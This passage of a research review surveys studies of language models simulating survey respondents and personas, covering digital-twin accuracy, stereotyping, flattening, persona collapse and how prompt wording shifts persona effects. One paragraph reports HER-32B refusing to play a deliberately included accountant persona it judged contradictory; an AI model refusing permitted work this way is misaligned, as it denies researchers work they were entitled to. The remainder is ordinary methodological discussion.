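Hyper-rationality was the one distortion that fuller descriptions didn't reduce. The evidence comes from five economic games that participants played for real money, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Park and colleagues scaled each choice from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the simulation's choice and the person's. It was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the combined description, not a significant difference. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given 0.28, and people repeating the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The fine-tuned model did slightly better, at 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

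Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what people say they value, which may not predict what they do when their money or reputation is at stake.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that rich descriptions added little on a much wider range of questions. The researchers built each person's digital twin from more than 500 of that person's answers, covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article. To score accuracy, they divided the difference between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

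| Description | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy scores are close together partly because an answer near the middle of a scale is seldom far wrong. The correlation is more informative because it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same. By that measure the 500 answers helped, but the correlation of 0.197 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence. The twins were not much better at estimating averages. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people would give about as accurate an estimate as the whole set of twins.

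These results are hard to compare with those of Park and colleagues, who counted exact matches and used a different model. Still, the results most likely differ because of how closely the description relates to the question. Someone's answers to other questions in the General Social Survey are good evidence of their social attitudes, while a personality test is much weaker evidence of whether they will share a particular article.

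Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. The study used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that covers subjects such as work, housing, health and migration. It scored answers much as Peng and colleagues did, but gave no partial credit on questions whose options have no order. Qwen 3 was 10.8 points more accurate with everything available about a person than with no description, whereas Peng and colleagues found a gain of only 1.4 points. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the descriptions, so a model predicting an answer about housing usually had other answers about housing to work from. They removed near-duplicate questions, but the subjects still overlapped.

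Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, avoided that overlap. They interviewed homeowners about windows and doors for roughly half an hour, then tested the twins on advertisements, mailers and marketing claims that the interviews had not discussed. An interview with fixed questions raised the accuracy of predicted ratings from 0.726 with demographics alone to 0.742. People said over 50% more to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions, but the resulting twins were about as accurate (0.743). Adding the person's reaction to one similar advertisement or mailer did improve the predicted ratings, so one relevant answer can help more than a longer interview.

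Verasight found a similar divide in its own tests of digital twins, which came within about two points of a real poll on President Trump's approval rating but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

### Better distributions, but not better individuals

Some researchers need only the distribution of answers in a population, and for them a description can be useful even if it says little about each person. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, compared the two uses with a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. They built personas from information collected before 2023 and tested them on 500 people's later answers. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questionnaires:

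| Description | Answers that matched the person's | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It fell by 42% from the first row to the last, while the share of matching answers rose by only 5.3 percentage points.

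One reason is that the distance ignores who gave which answer. If 60% of a city's residents support a rent cap, a simulation that picks 60% of them at random as supporters gets a perfect score but matches only 52% of individuals on average. It would match 60% by saying that everyone supports the cap. Without a description, a post-trained model tends to repeat the same answer, so adding descriptions can bring the distribution closer to the human one partly by making the answers vary. Jia and colleagues didn't test how much of the improvement came from this, which they could have done by simulating each person with someone else's description.

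The personas also failed to reproduce the groups of like-minded people found among real respondents. Jia and colleagues sorted the real respondents into clusters with similar answers, did the same for the personas, and compared the two groupings on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Most scores were close to 0, and the best for any model and description was 0.133. A company that used such personas to divide its customers into segments could therefore get the segments wrong even if the totals looked convincing.

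Accuracy was highest for questions that had few options and that most people answered the same way, and for people whose answers were common. Personas reproduced the distributions of answers best for family, politics and religion, and worst for social integration, leisure and personality. There were no large differences by gender, age or type of household. This limits the method's usefulness, because researchers most need data on questions that divide people, and can often guess the result when most people agree.

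### Arranging a survey history

A company or research institute that already has hundreds of answers from each person must decide which to put in the prompt. Kinzinger and Hartmann started with 38 demographic facts and added up to 728 other answers in four equal batches. Averaged over three open-weight models and several kinds of prompt, accuracy rose by 5.2 points and the correlation with people's answers rose by about 0.22. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the second and third batches. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the questions that were hardest to answer without a description, and by 2.2 points on the easiest.

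Batches of answers chosen at random worked as well as starting with the questions that people answered most differently. Kinzinger and Hartmann had expected that starting with those questions would help, since an answer that nearly everyone gives reveals little about a particular person. They conclude that the number of answers in the prompt matters more than which ones it contains. But they didn't test choosing the answers most relevant to the question, which gave a small improvement in the Dutch study.

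The form of the history also matters. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared a written summary of each person with the original questions and answers, laid out as a conversation. The conversation was more accurate by 7.2 points for Ministral 3 and 6.2 for Gemma 4, but only by 0.8 for Qwen 3, a difference that could be due to chance. With all the answers included, the conversation took nearly three times as many tokens as the summary. The summaries were less precise than the original answers. For example, when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take her attention away, one woman chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. Her summary included only that she does not react annoyed, which would also fit a milder answer.

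*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) found that rewriting a person's survey history can also make a model more accurate. For 100 people from the panel that Peng and colleagues used, a model wrote a three-part profile of each person's background, way of making decisions, and values. Two small versions of GPT-5.4 were 1.27 and 1.19 points more accurate with these profiles than with the full survey transcripts.

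Most of the gain came from the part on values. Adding it to the other two parts raised accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points in the two models, while adding the part on decision-making did not significantly raise it overall. Removing the headings made no detectable difference, so the content of the profile seems to matter more than its labels. The improvement was largely confined to questions about prices, which made up a third of the score, and the part on values drew on what people had earlier said they would pay for things. When all 17 tasks counted equally, the profile still had a significant advantage over the transcript in only one of the two models.

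These studies conflict less than they seem to. A summary can leave out the exact answers needed for a prediction, and a long transcript can make them hard to pick out among hundreds of others. The most accurate prompts in the Dutch study avoided both problems by combining a short profile with the original answers to the most closely related questions. But adding those answers raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by only one percentage point, and nobody has yet compared this combination with a full transcript for the same people and questions.

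## Why simulated groups come out too uniform

The simulations in the study by Park and colleagues varied less than the people they represented, even when built from a long interview and a set of survey answers. Lack of variety is one of three easily confused ways to misrepresent a group.

### Stereotype, caricature and flattening

A stereotype gets the typical member of a group wrong. For example, a model stereotypes landlords if it portrays the typical landlord in a city as owning a whole street when most own a single flat. A caricature exaggerates the differences between groups, while flattening portrays the members of a group as more alike than they are.

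In this invented example, five landlords and five tenants rate their support for a rent cap from 0 to 10.

| | Landlords | Average | Tenants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 4 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 6 |
| Flattened simulation | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| Caricatured simulation | 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 4, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 7 |

The flattened simulation gets both averages right, so a researcher who compared only averages would find nothing wrong with it. But none of its landlords lean towards the cap, while two of the five real ones do. In the caricatured simulation, landlords differ from each other as much as real landlords do, but the gap between landlords and tenants is twice as large as the real one.

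Flattening can also cause caricature by exaggerating some differences between groups, and it can erase others. Suppose 60% of landlords and 40% of tenants oppose the cap, a total variation distance of 0.2. If a model always gives each group's most common answer, every simulated landlord opposes the cap, every simulated tenant supports it, and the distance rises to 1. But if 80% of landlords and 60% of tenants oppose it, the same model makes the two groups identical.

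Researchers don't all use these words in the same way. Peng and colleagues call a digital twin's answers stereotyped when they are closer to those of a twin built from demographics alone than to the person's own. This is an error about an individual, and it can happen even if the model represents the group accurately.

### Words that set a group apart

Linguists call a category marked if speakers tend to mention it and unmarked if they take it for granted. American texts, for example, usually mention a person's race only if the person isn't white. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used this idea to look for stereotypes without a prepared list. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of people of five races or ethnicities and three genders, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then searched for marked words, which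 are significantly more common in descriptions of a marked group than in those of the unmarked one (white people for race, men for gender).

Suppose "resilience" accounts for 20 of 10,000 words about Black women and 2 of 10,000 words about white people. The odds of the word are about ten times as high in the first set, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. The standard error of the logarithm is roughly √(1/20 + 1/2), or 0.74, which gives a score of 2.3 / 0.74 ≈ 3.1. Scores above 1.96 count as significant. If the word appeared only 4 times in the first set, the score would be 0.8 and the difference could easily be due to chance. The full method also adjusts for how common each word is in the other descriptions. For a group defined by both race and gender, a word has to pass the test against white people and against men.

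The marked words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience". The words for nonbinary people were mostly about gender itself, such as "identity", "norms" and "expectations". None of the top words was negative, but Cheng and colleagues argue that favourable words can still do harm, and cite research that links the image of the strong Black woman to psychological distress.

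They also compared the models with Black and white Americans who had answered similar prompts in an earlier study. The models used more words from a published list of racial stereotypes than the people did, but only inoffensive ones such as "tall" and "athletic". "Lazy" and "violent", also on the list, never appeared.

Marked words show how descriptions of groups differ, but not whether those differences are accurate. "Freckles" was a marked word for white people, which hardly anyone would call a stereotype. "Hijab" was one for Middle Eastern women, and whether that misrepresents them depends on how many of them wear one. The method also can't detect flattening directly, because a word can be common in a group's descriptions whether or not the descriptions are all alike. *Marked Personas* is now mainly a historical record of particular models. But *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found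 similar words two years later, though fewer when the prompt used a name or an interview format.

### Personas that talk mostly about themselves

When GPT-4 simulated a nonbinary person commenting on computers and electronics, the comments were mostly about identity. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, treat this as caricature, which they define by two conditions. A classifier must be able to tell the persona's comments from those of an unspecified "person", and the comments must shift from the topic towards the persona's defining features. They measured the second condition on a scale where 0 means the text resembles a generic comment on the topic, and 1 means it resembles what the model writes for that persona when given no topic.

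The test covered 15 personas on an imaginary online forum. Caricature scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, probably because a vague topic leaves the model with little to write about except the persona.

The simulated women had low caricature scores, yet one of them wrote an enthusiastic comment about her new vacuum cleaner when given no topic. So a persona can be a stereotype without being much of a caricature. The scores also compare the model's output only with other output from the same model. Real conservatives and liberals differ on many topics, and this method can't show whether the model makes those differences too large.

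Some people hold views that are unusual for their group. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They gave seven models personas that combined a group with an opinion, such as a liberal who supports more military spending, and asked for statements such a person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged which side each statement took, and its judgments closely matched those of human judges.

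| Share of statements that took the requested side | Opinion only | Opinion fits the group | Opinion doesn't fit the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Averaged over the three subjects, the models did 9.7 points worse when the opinion didn't fit the group. The task was easy because the prompt stated the opinion outright. But when the prompt added "liberal" to an opinion that liberals seldom hold, the models were more likely to argue the opposite than when it left the group out. Simulations like these would lose the people whose unusual opinions make a group varied.

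Of the seven models, GPT-3.5 followed the requested opinion most reliably, but its statements were also the most alike. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### Comparing simulated groups with their members

Researchers need answers from real members of a group to measure flattening. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, collected answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities and asked four models the same open-ended questions. They took 100 answers from each source for each group.

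They argue that a model learns a group's views partly from outsiders, because people seldom state their identity in what they write online. When a text does mention that someone is blind, the author may well be a sighted person writing about them. The model would then learn a stereotype, which here means what others imagine the typical member of a group to be like.

The results partly support this. On a question about what it is like to belong to the group in American society, there were 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. The result for white people may be because they rarely mention their own race, while other people do mention it. The effect disappeared when the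 task was to judge whether a message was toxic, but descriptions of identity changed the answers very little on that task.

Flattening was much more widespread, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 attempts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Simulated nonbinary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns. One real participant identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they", a complication missing from the simulated answers.

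One possible remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable tokens more often. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's answers were still less varied in meaning than people's. They contained as many different words and phrases, but only because GPT-4 had started to write nonsense.

### Persona collapse

A longer description ought to separate personas that share a race or gender. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes ranging from age and country to hobbies and criminal record. The researchers started with 2,000 random combinations and removed the incomplete or contradictory ones, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight post-trained models then played each persona while taking a 44-item personality test, judging 131 moral dilemmas and writing three self-introductions.

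They named the clustering of responses that they found persona collapse. To measure it, they treated each persona's 44 personality answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and compared these points with the answers of 2,058 Americans:

- Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one persona nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than the person's fifth-closest real neighbour.
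- Uniformity is how evenly the personas are spread out. The statistic is 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 as the points form tight clumps. (A uniform population in this sense is evenly spread, not made up of similar people.)
- Complexity is the number of independent ways in which similar personas differ from each other. If all the points lay along one line, complexity would be 1, however long the line was.

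They also calculated the effective range of answers to each question:

effective range = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of personas choosing each of the five options. An even split between all five gives 5. If three options have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Those answers are less varied than an even split between two options, which would give 2.

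These are the personality results for five of the eight models:

| | Effective range | Coverage | Uniformity (0.5 is a random scatter) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.69 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.98 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

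The human coverage score of 1.00 comes from comparing the sample with itself. A new sample of 1,144 people from the same population should score about 0.89, because the chance that someone's five closest neighbours all come from the original sample is roughly (2,057 / 3,201)⁵, or 0.11. Qwen3-4B's coverage is therefore not far below what a new sample of real people would score. But its complexity is only half the human value, so its personas reach most parts of the human range but differ from their neighbours in fewer ways.

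MiniMax-M2-Her shows why a single measure of variety is not enough. Its effective range and complexity are higher than the human sample's, but almost none of its personas resemble anyone in that sample. Much of this variety seems to be noise. In the self-introductions, the assigned persona explained only about 17% of the variation in features such as vocabulary and emotional tone.

Results on one task also don't predict results on another. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option for 84% of its personality answers but had the widest effective range of any model on the moral dilemmas, at 4.27. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, with a range of 1.20 on the dilemmas and the same answer from all 1,144 personas in 17 of the 131 cases.

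### The most faithful models exaggerate the most

Each persona's description included personality traits, so Xiao and colleagues could check whether, for example, personas described as extraverted scored higher on extraversion. They measured fidelity as the rank correlation between description and score. They also measured how many standard deviations separated the scores of personas described as high and low on a trait.

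All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had gaps of more than 6. Qwen3-32B had both the highest fidelity, 0.94, and the largest gap, 13.7. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest fidelity, 0.41, and a gap of only 1.1.

Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with a gap of 2, which they say personality researchers regard as very large. That benchmark is a little too strict for groups chosen by their level of the trait, because splitting people down the middle on a bell-shaped trait would already give a gap of about 2.6. But the models' gaps are still several times too large, so a simulated introvert doesn't resemble a somewhat quiet person who enjoys the occasional party.

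The measure of fidelity partly explains the result. The correlation can be close to 1 only if hardly anyone described as low on a trait outscores someone described as high. Real groups overlap more than that, so a realistic simulation would score lower on fidelity. Developers who choose a model by how clearly it expresses each persona may therefore pick the one that exaggerates personas most.

Training a model to play characters did not solve this either. Xiao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with CoSER-Qwen-32B, which was trained on literary characters, and HER-32B, which had further training by reinforcement learning. Coverage, meaning how much of the human range the simulated population reached, fell from 0.64 to 0.56 and then to 0.49. Training Llama-3.1-8B on literary characters reduced its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Persona training did reduce exaggeration in the Qwen models, where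 the trait gap fell from 13.7 to 9.6 and then to 6.7.

### Which attributes disappear

In the self-introductions, the models stated the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but political outlook only 57%, age 30% and social class 23%. These figures come from keyword matching, which would have missed a persona who conveyed social class by describing a job or a neighbourhood. Still, if simulated people seldom express their class, differences between rich and poor are likely to be among the first to disappear.

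Demographic stereotyping explains less of the models' moral judgments than the paper's abstract suggests. Politics, gender, country and social class together accounted for 0.3% to 1.3% of the variation in the eight models' answers. On this task, the models appear to have ignored most of each description rather than reducing people to their demographics.

In a more striking example, HER-32B refused to play an accountant because the profile seemed contradictory. It gave the persona's lack of education as one reason, which is reasonable, but it also said that a neurotic and disagreeable person might not suit a stable accounting career. The researchers had deliberately kept such profiles in the sample because such people exist in real life.

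The human comparison has limits too. The 2,058 real people were all American, while the personas came from several countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, so we would expect some mismatch even from a perfect simulation. The study had no human answers for the moral dilemmas or the self-introductions, so on those tasks it can compare models only with each other.

### Possible causes

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the more probable answer. But pre-training doesn't favour a model that always gives the commonest answer. It penalises the model by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 60% of writers oppose a rent cap and 40% support it. A model that assigns those probabilities has a lower average penalty than one that assigns 90% and 10%:

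- Matching the writers: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67
- Favouring the majority: −0.6 × ln 0.9 − 0.4 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.98

The penalty in pretraining is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real share of each opinion, so pretraining should preserve minority opinions. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested had also gone through post-training, which is therefore the more likely cause of the uniformity.

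Comparisons of base and post-trained models support this. Grief-Albert and colleagues had three pairs of open-weight models answer economic questions as members of six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The post-trained models' answers were also 8 to 14 times more similar in wording. Uniformity within groups may partly explain the doubled differences, since groups can easily look too far apart when each group's members all give the same answer.

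The base models had the opposite fault, making groups too similar. They were also better than their post-trained versions at reproducing which groups were close to each other. But some of the contrast could come from the prompts, since the base models were given a dialogue to continue and the post-trained ones an instruction.

It is less clear which part of post-training reduces variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two assistants, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages. Think lost most of its variety while learning from example replies. Instruct kept more until the next stage, which teaches a model to prefer some replies over others. The paper recommends taking example replies from several differently trained models, because a model that learns from the replies of only one or two related models reproduces their narrow range.

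*The Chameleon's Limit* tested no base models, so it can't show how much persona collapse existed before reinforcement learning with human feedback. An earlier version of the paper nonetheless says that the collapse follows directly from that training. That version also compared MiniMax-M2-Her with the model it came from. Reinforcement learning for role-play had widened the effective range from 3.66 to 4.49 and cut coverage from 0.55 to 0.06, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make answers more alike.

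Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training might have this effect because the Assistant acts as a bottleneck, with one character imitating all the others. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training concentrates probability on fewer outputs and no character is involved. Researchers would have to look at how the model represents different personas internally to tell these explanations apart.

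The prompt may also contribute. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding attributes to personas made the model's internal representations of them more similar, and attributes this to interference between attributes rather than to the length of the prompt. Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that fuller descriptions made answers more varied. The findings may differ because an interview contains facts that bear directly on many of the questions, whereas a list of 26 attributes may contain little that helps with any one of them.

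How uniform the answers are also depends on the question. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), separately prompted characters concentrated on a single option in 85% of cases. The effect was strongest when one answer seemed the only rational choice, but it also occurred with matters of taste such as food preferences, where 96% of the characters chose the same option.

That paper's alternative is to ask the model what share of a population would choose each option. Post-trained models are better at this than at playing the individuals. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for the shares, its average distance from the real answers was 0.213, less than half its distance when it answered as individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, at 0.142. This method avoids persona collapse, but it produces only percentages, so it doesn't help a researcher who needs to interview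 simulated people or ask them several related questions.

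## How wording changes a persona, and whether the effect carries over

A researcher who wants to interview simulated people still has to write a prompt that introduces each of them. Here are five ways to introduce the same woman:

- Direct: "You are a Hispanic woman."
- Third person: "Think of a Hispanic woman."
- Interview: an interviewer asks about her gender and ethnicity, and the prompt already contains her answers.
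- Name: "You are a person named Ms. Garcia."
- Categories: "You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'."

Each version resembles a different kind of document. Role-play instructions begin with "You are", while "Think of" invites a third-person description. Interview transcripts contain people's own answers, often about matters other than ethnicity. A news story about a Ms. Garcia is more likely to discuss her job than Hispanic women in general, and lists of categories come from forms and datasets. In the hidden-speaker account, each opening would make different writers more probable. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) proposes a similar explanation, but it examined only the models' output, not which training texts they drew on.

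### Nine prompts for the same groups

The researchers first looked at how 47 earlier papers had introduced personas. Thirty used the direct format and four used interviews. To state the identity, 26 used a plain label such as "Hispanic woman" and four used names.

The researchers then combined three role formats (direct, third person and interview) with three identity cues (a label, a list of categories, and a surname with a title). Five open-weight, post-trained models played members of 15 demographic groups, covering five races or ethnicities and three genders. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, and for eight of the groups they also answered 100 Pew Research Center survey questions.

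The table shows how much two of the changes mattered. The counts of marked words exclude words repeated from the prompt. Survey distance is the Wasserstein distance from real people's answers. Negative numbers are improvements.

| | Marked words: name instead of label | Marked words: interview instead of direct | Survey distance: name instead of label | Survey distance: interview instead of direct |
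|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.005 | −0.019 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +0.001 | −0.006 |

Names and the interview format both reduced marked words in every model. According to the paper's abstract, both also brought opinions closer to those of real people. On the survey, however, only the interview format helped consistently, with small but significant improvements in four models. Names helped one model and hurt another.

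"Think of" produced about as many marked words as "You are". This is some evidence against the idea that the third person evokes outsiders' writing, because "Think of" should then have produced more stereotypes.

The format had a much larger effect on which language the models used. Every prompt was in English, but when OLMo-2-32B was told to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were in another language. None were when the prompt used a name or an interview format. The researchers connect this to a stereotype of Hispanic Americans as permanent foreigners. The interview format did not always prevent the switch. When the interview stated the ethnicity, 12.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's Hispanic self-descriptions were still not in English.

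Gemma-3-27B's results need particular caution. In the interview format, the model often answered as an AI assistant, and for some groups it never stayed in character. The researchers excluded those replies, so the model's figures for marked words cover only replies that stayed in character.

### Which groups and models did worst

Texts for Hispanic personas had significantly more marked words than those for white personas in four of the five models, and were less varied in all five. Texts for Middle Eastern personas had more marked words in three models and were less varied in four. Texts for nonbinary personas were less varied than those for men in four models, but had significantly more marked words in only one.

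The ranking was different in the survey, where simulated answers were closest to those of real Black Americans and furthest from those of white Americans. The survey data did not cover nonbinary or Middle Eastern people. So a model can write stereotyped biographies for a group and still estimate that group's opinions comparatively well.

Under most prompts, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the largest models tested, gave answers further from people's survey answers than random answers were. The much smaller OLMo-2-7B did best, with an average distance of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

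The large models' problem was partly overconfidence. Llama-3.3-70B was good at identifying the most common answer in each group, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999. Suppose 60% of a group supports a rent cap. A model that puts all its probability on support misplaces 40% of the group, while one that splits it evenly between support and opposition misplaces only 10%. A small model can therefore score better in this comparison by being less confident, even if it has no more information about the group.

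### Whether self-descriptions should differ by group

The researchers count fewer marked words as an improvement because they think a model's self-descriptions should not differ based on race or gender alone. They argue that these traits are only a small part of anyone's identity, and that there is little evidence that they alone distinguish how real people describe themselves.

Cheng and colleagues report an earlier experiment that gives this some support. Black and white Americans described themselves as they were and as an imagined person of a given race. Descriptions of imagined Black people contained the most stereotypes, so some apparent differences between groups are invented.

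But this doesn't show that real people describe themselves the same way in every group. Some Hispanic women presumably mention speaking Spanish or where their parents grew up. A model that completely ignored its persona would also score perfectly by this standard. A better benchmark would be self-descriptions from real people in all 15 groups, which the study did not collect.

The problem matters most for names. The researchers chose "Jeanbaptiste" as a surname associated with Black Americans, but a model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. A model that misses a persona's ethnicity will write fewer stereotypes about it. Weeber and colleagues also found that names in the system prompt were a weak cue to the user's identity.

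A label may also make ethnicity seem relevant to the question. A prompt that introduces someone as a Hispanic woman and then asks her to describe herself suggests that she should mention her ethnicity, while a prompt that calls her Ms. Garcia doesn't. This could explain much of the advantage of names, even if they don't improve how the model represents Hispanic women. The evidence for interviews is stronger because they reduced marked words and also brought survey answers closer to those of real people.

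### Measuring the effect of one attribute

Researchers who find a wording that works may want to use it with a new model, or reword it without starting again. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings about a persona in one setting still hold in another.

They measured a persona effect by changing one attribute in a prompt and seeing how far the log odds of an answer moved. The log odds of an answer with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so they are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In this invented example, a model decides whether a tenant and a landlord would support a rent cap:

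| | Tenant | Landlord | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% (log odds 0) | 25% (−1.10) | 1.10 |
| After post-training | 75% (1.10) | 10% (−2.20) | 3.30 |

The gain is the second effect divided by the first, here 3.30 / 1.10 = 3. Log odds are useful for this because making a model uniformly more confident multiplies all of them by the same number. If post-training did nothing else, every attribute would have the same gain.

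Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes, from age and country to risk tolerance and sleep quality. They used seven pairs of open-weight base and post-trained models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt asked the model to choose between two answers to a question about an opinion, a decision or a social judgment.

Post-training on example replies strengthened persona effects in OLMo-3 for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three question types.

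### Predictable without being portable

To find out whether such differences were regular, Zhou and colleagues estimated gains from 181 questions and used them to predict persona effects on 45 new ones. Their score is:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared effects)

Predicting that the persona has no effect scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 1. A single gain for everything scored between 0.62 and 0.79. Giving each combination of attribute and question type its own gain added 0.031 for OLMo-3 and 0.013 for Qwen2.5, the two pairs in which the improvement passed the strictest statistical test. So there is a modest pattern beyond overall strength, and accounting for it reduced the typical error in OLMo-3 by about 4%.

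Using that pattern from another model usually made predictions worse. The researchers took the gains from each pair, rescaled them once to suit a second pair, and used them to predict the second pair's effects. In 40 of 42 such transfers, these gains predicted the effects less well than a single gain for everything, and the difference was statistically significant in 29.

This can happen even when two sets of gains look almost identical. Suppose one model has gains of 1.1 for age and 0.9 for income, and another has 0.9 and 1.1. Their correlation without subtracting the average first is 0.98, because all the numbers are close to 1. But the first model has the larger gain for age, while the second has the larger gain for income. If the age and income effects were equally large in the base model, using the first model's gains for the second would produce about four times the squared error of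 using 1 for both.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a more flexible transfer, with a second adjustment that could reduce the weight of the borrowed pattern or ignore it. This removed the significant losses, but the median improvement over a single gain was only 0.0003. A researcher who saw only the good final predictions might conclude that the pattern had transferred, even though those predictions depended almost entirely on the second model's own data.

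### When the wording changes

Most researchers use one finished model and have no need to compare it with its base version. For them, the relevant test is whether persona effects measured with one prompt predict the effects after rewording. The original prompts asked which option "you" would choose. The new ones presented a "profile of the respondent" and asked for the respondent's selection. These are the Q² scores for post-trained models:

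| | Old effects, unchanged | Old effects, one multiplier | New multiplier for each attribute and question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

In Qwen3, rewording mainly changed how strongly the model responded to personas, and a single multiplier corrected most of that change. In OLMo-3, a single multiplier did not help because the attributes had changed relative to each other. Even with new multipliers, 16% to 25% of the squared effects remained unexplained in the six models, so rewording also changed how personas affected particular questions.

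Reuse worked better when the wording stayed the same. If only the sample questions at the start of the prompt changed, gains learned from two earlier prompts still beat a single gain in four of six pairs. Reuse also worked across personas from different countries. The researchers measured 16 psychological traits, values and emotional tendencies for personas in the United States, Argentina, Germany, Australia and India. In all five pairs tested, gains from one country provided at least 85% of the improvement available from measuring the new country directly. All the prompts were in English and the study included no real people from these countries, so the result concerns only the models' consistency.

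An effect measured with a short prompt may also nearly disappear in a long one. When Zhou and colleagues changed one trait in a full profile, the base models responded only 2% to 10% as strongly as they did to the trait alone. Testing attributes in isolation is therefore a poor way to predict their effect in a detailed persona.

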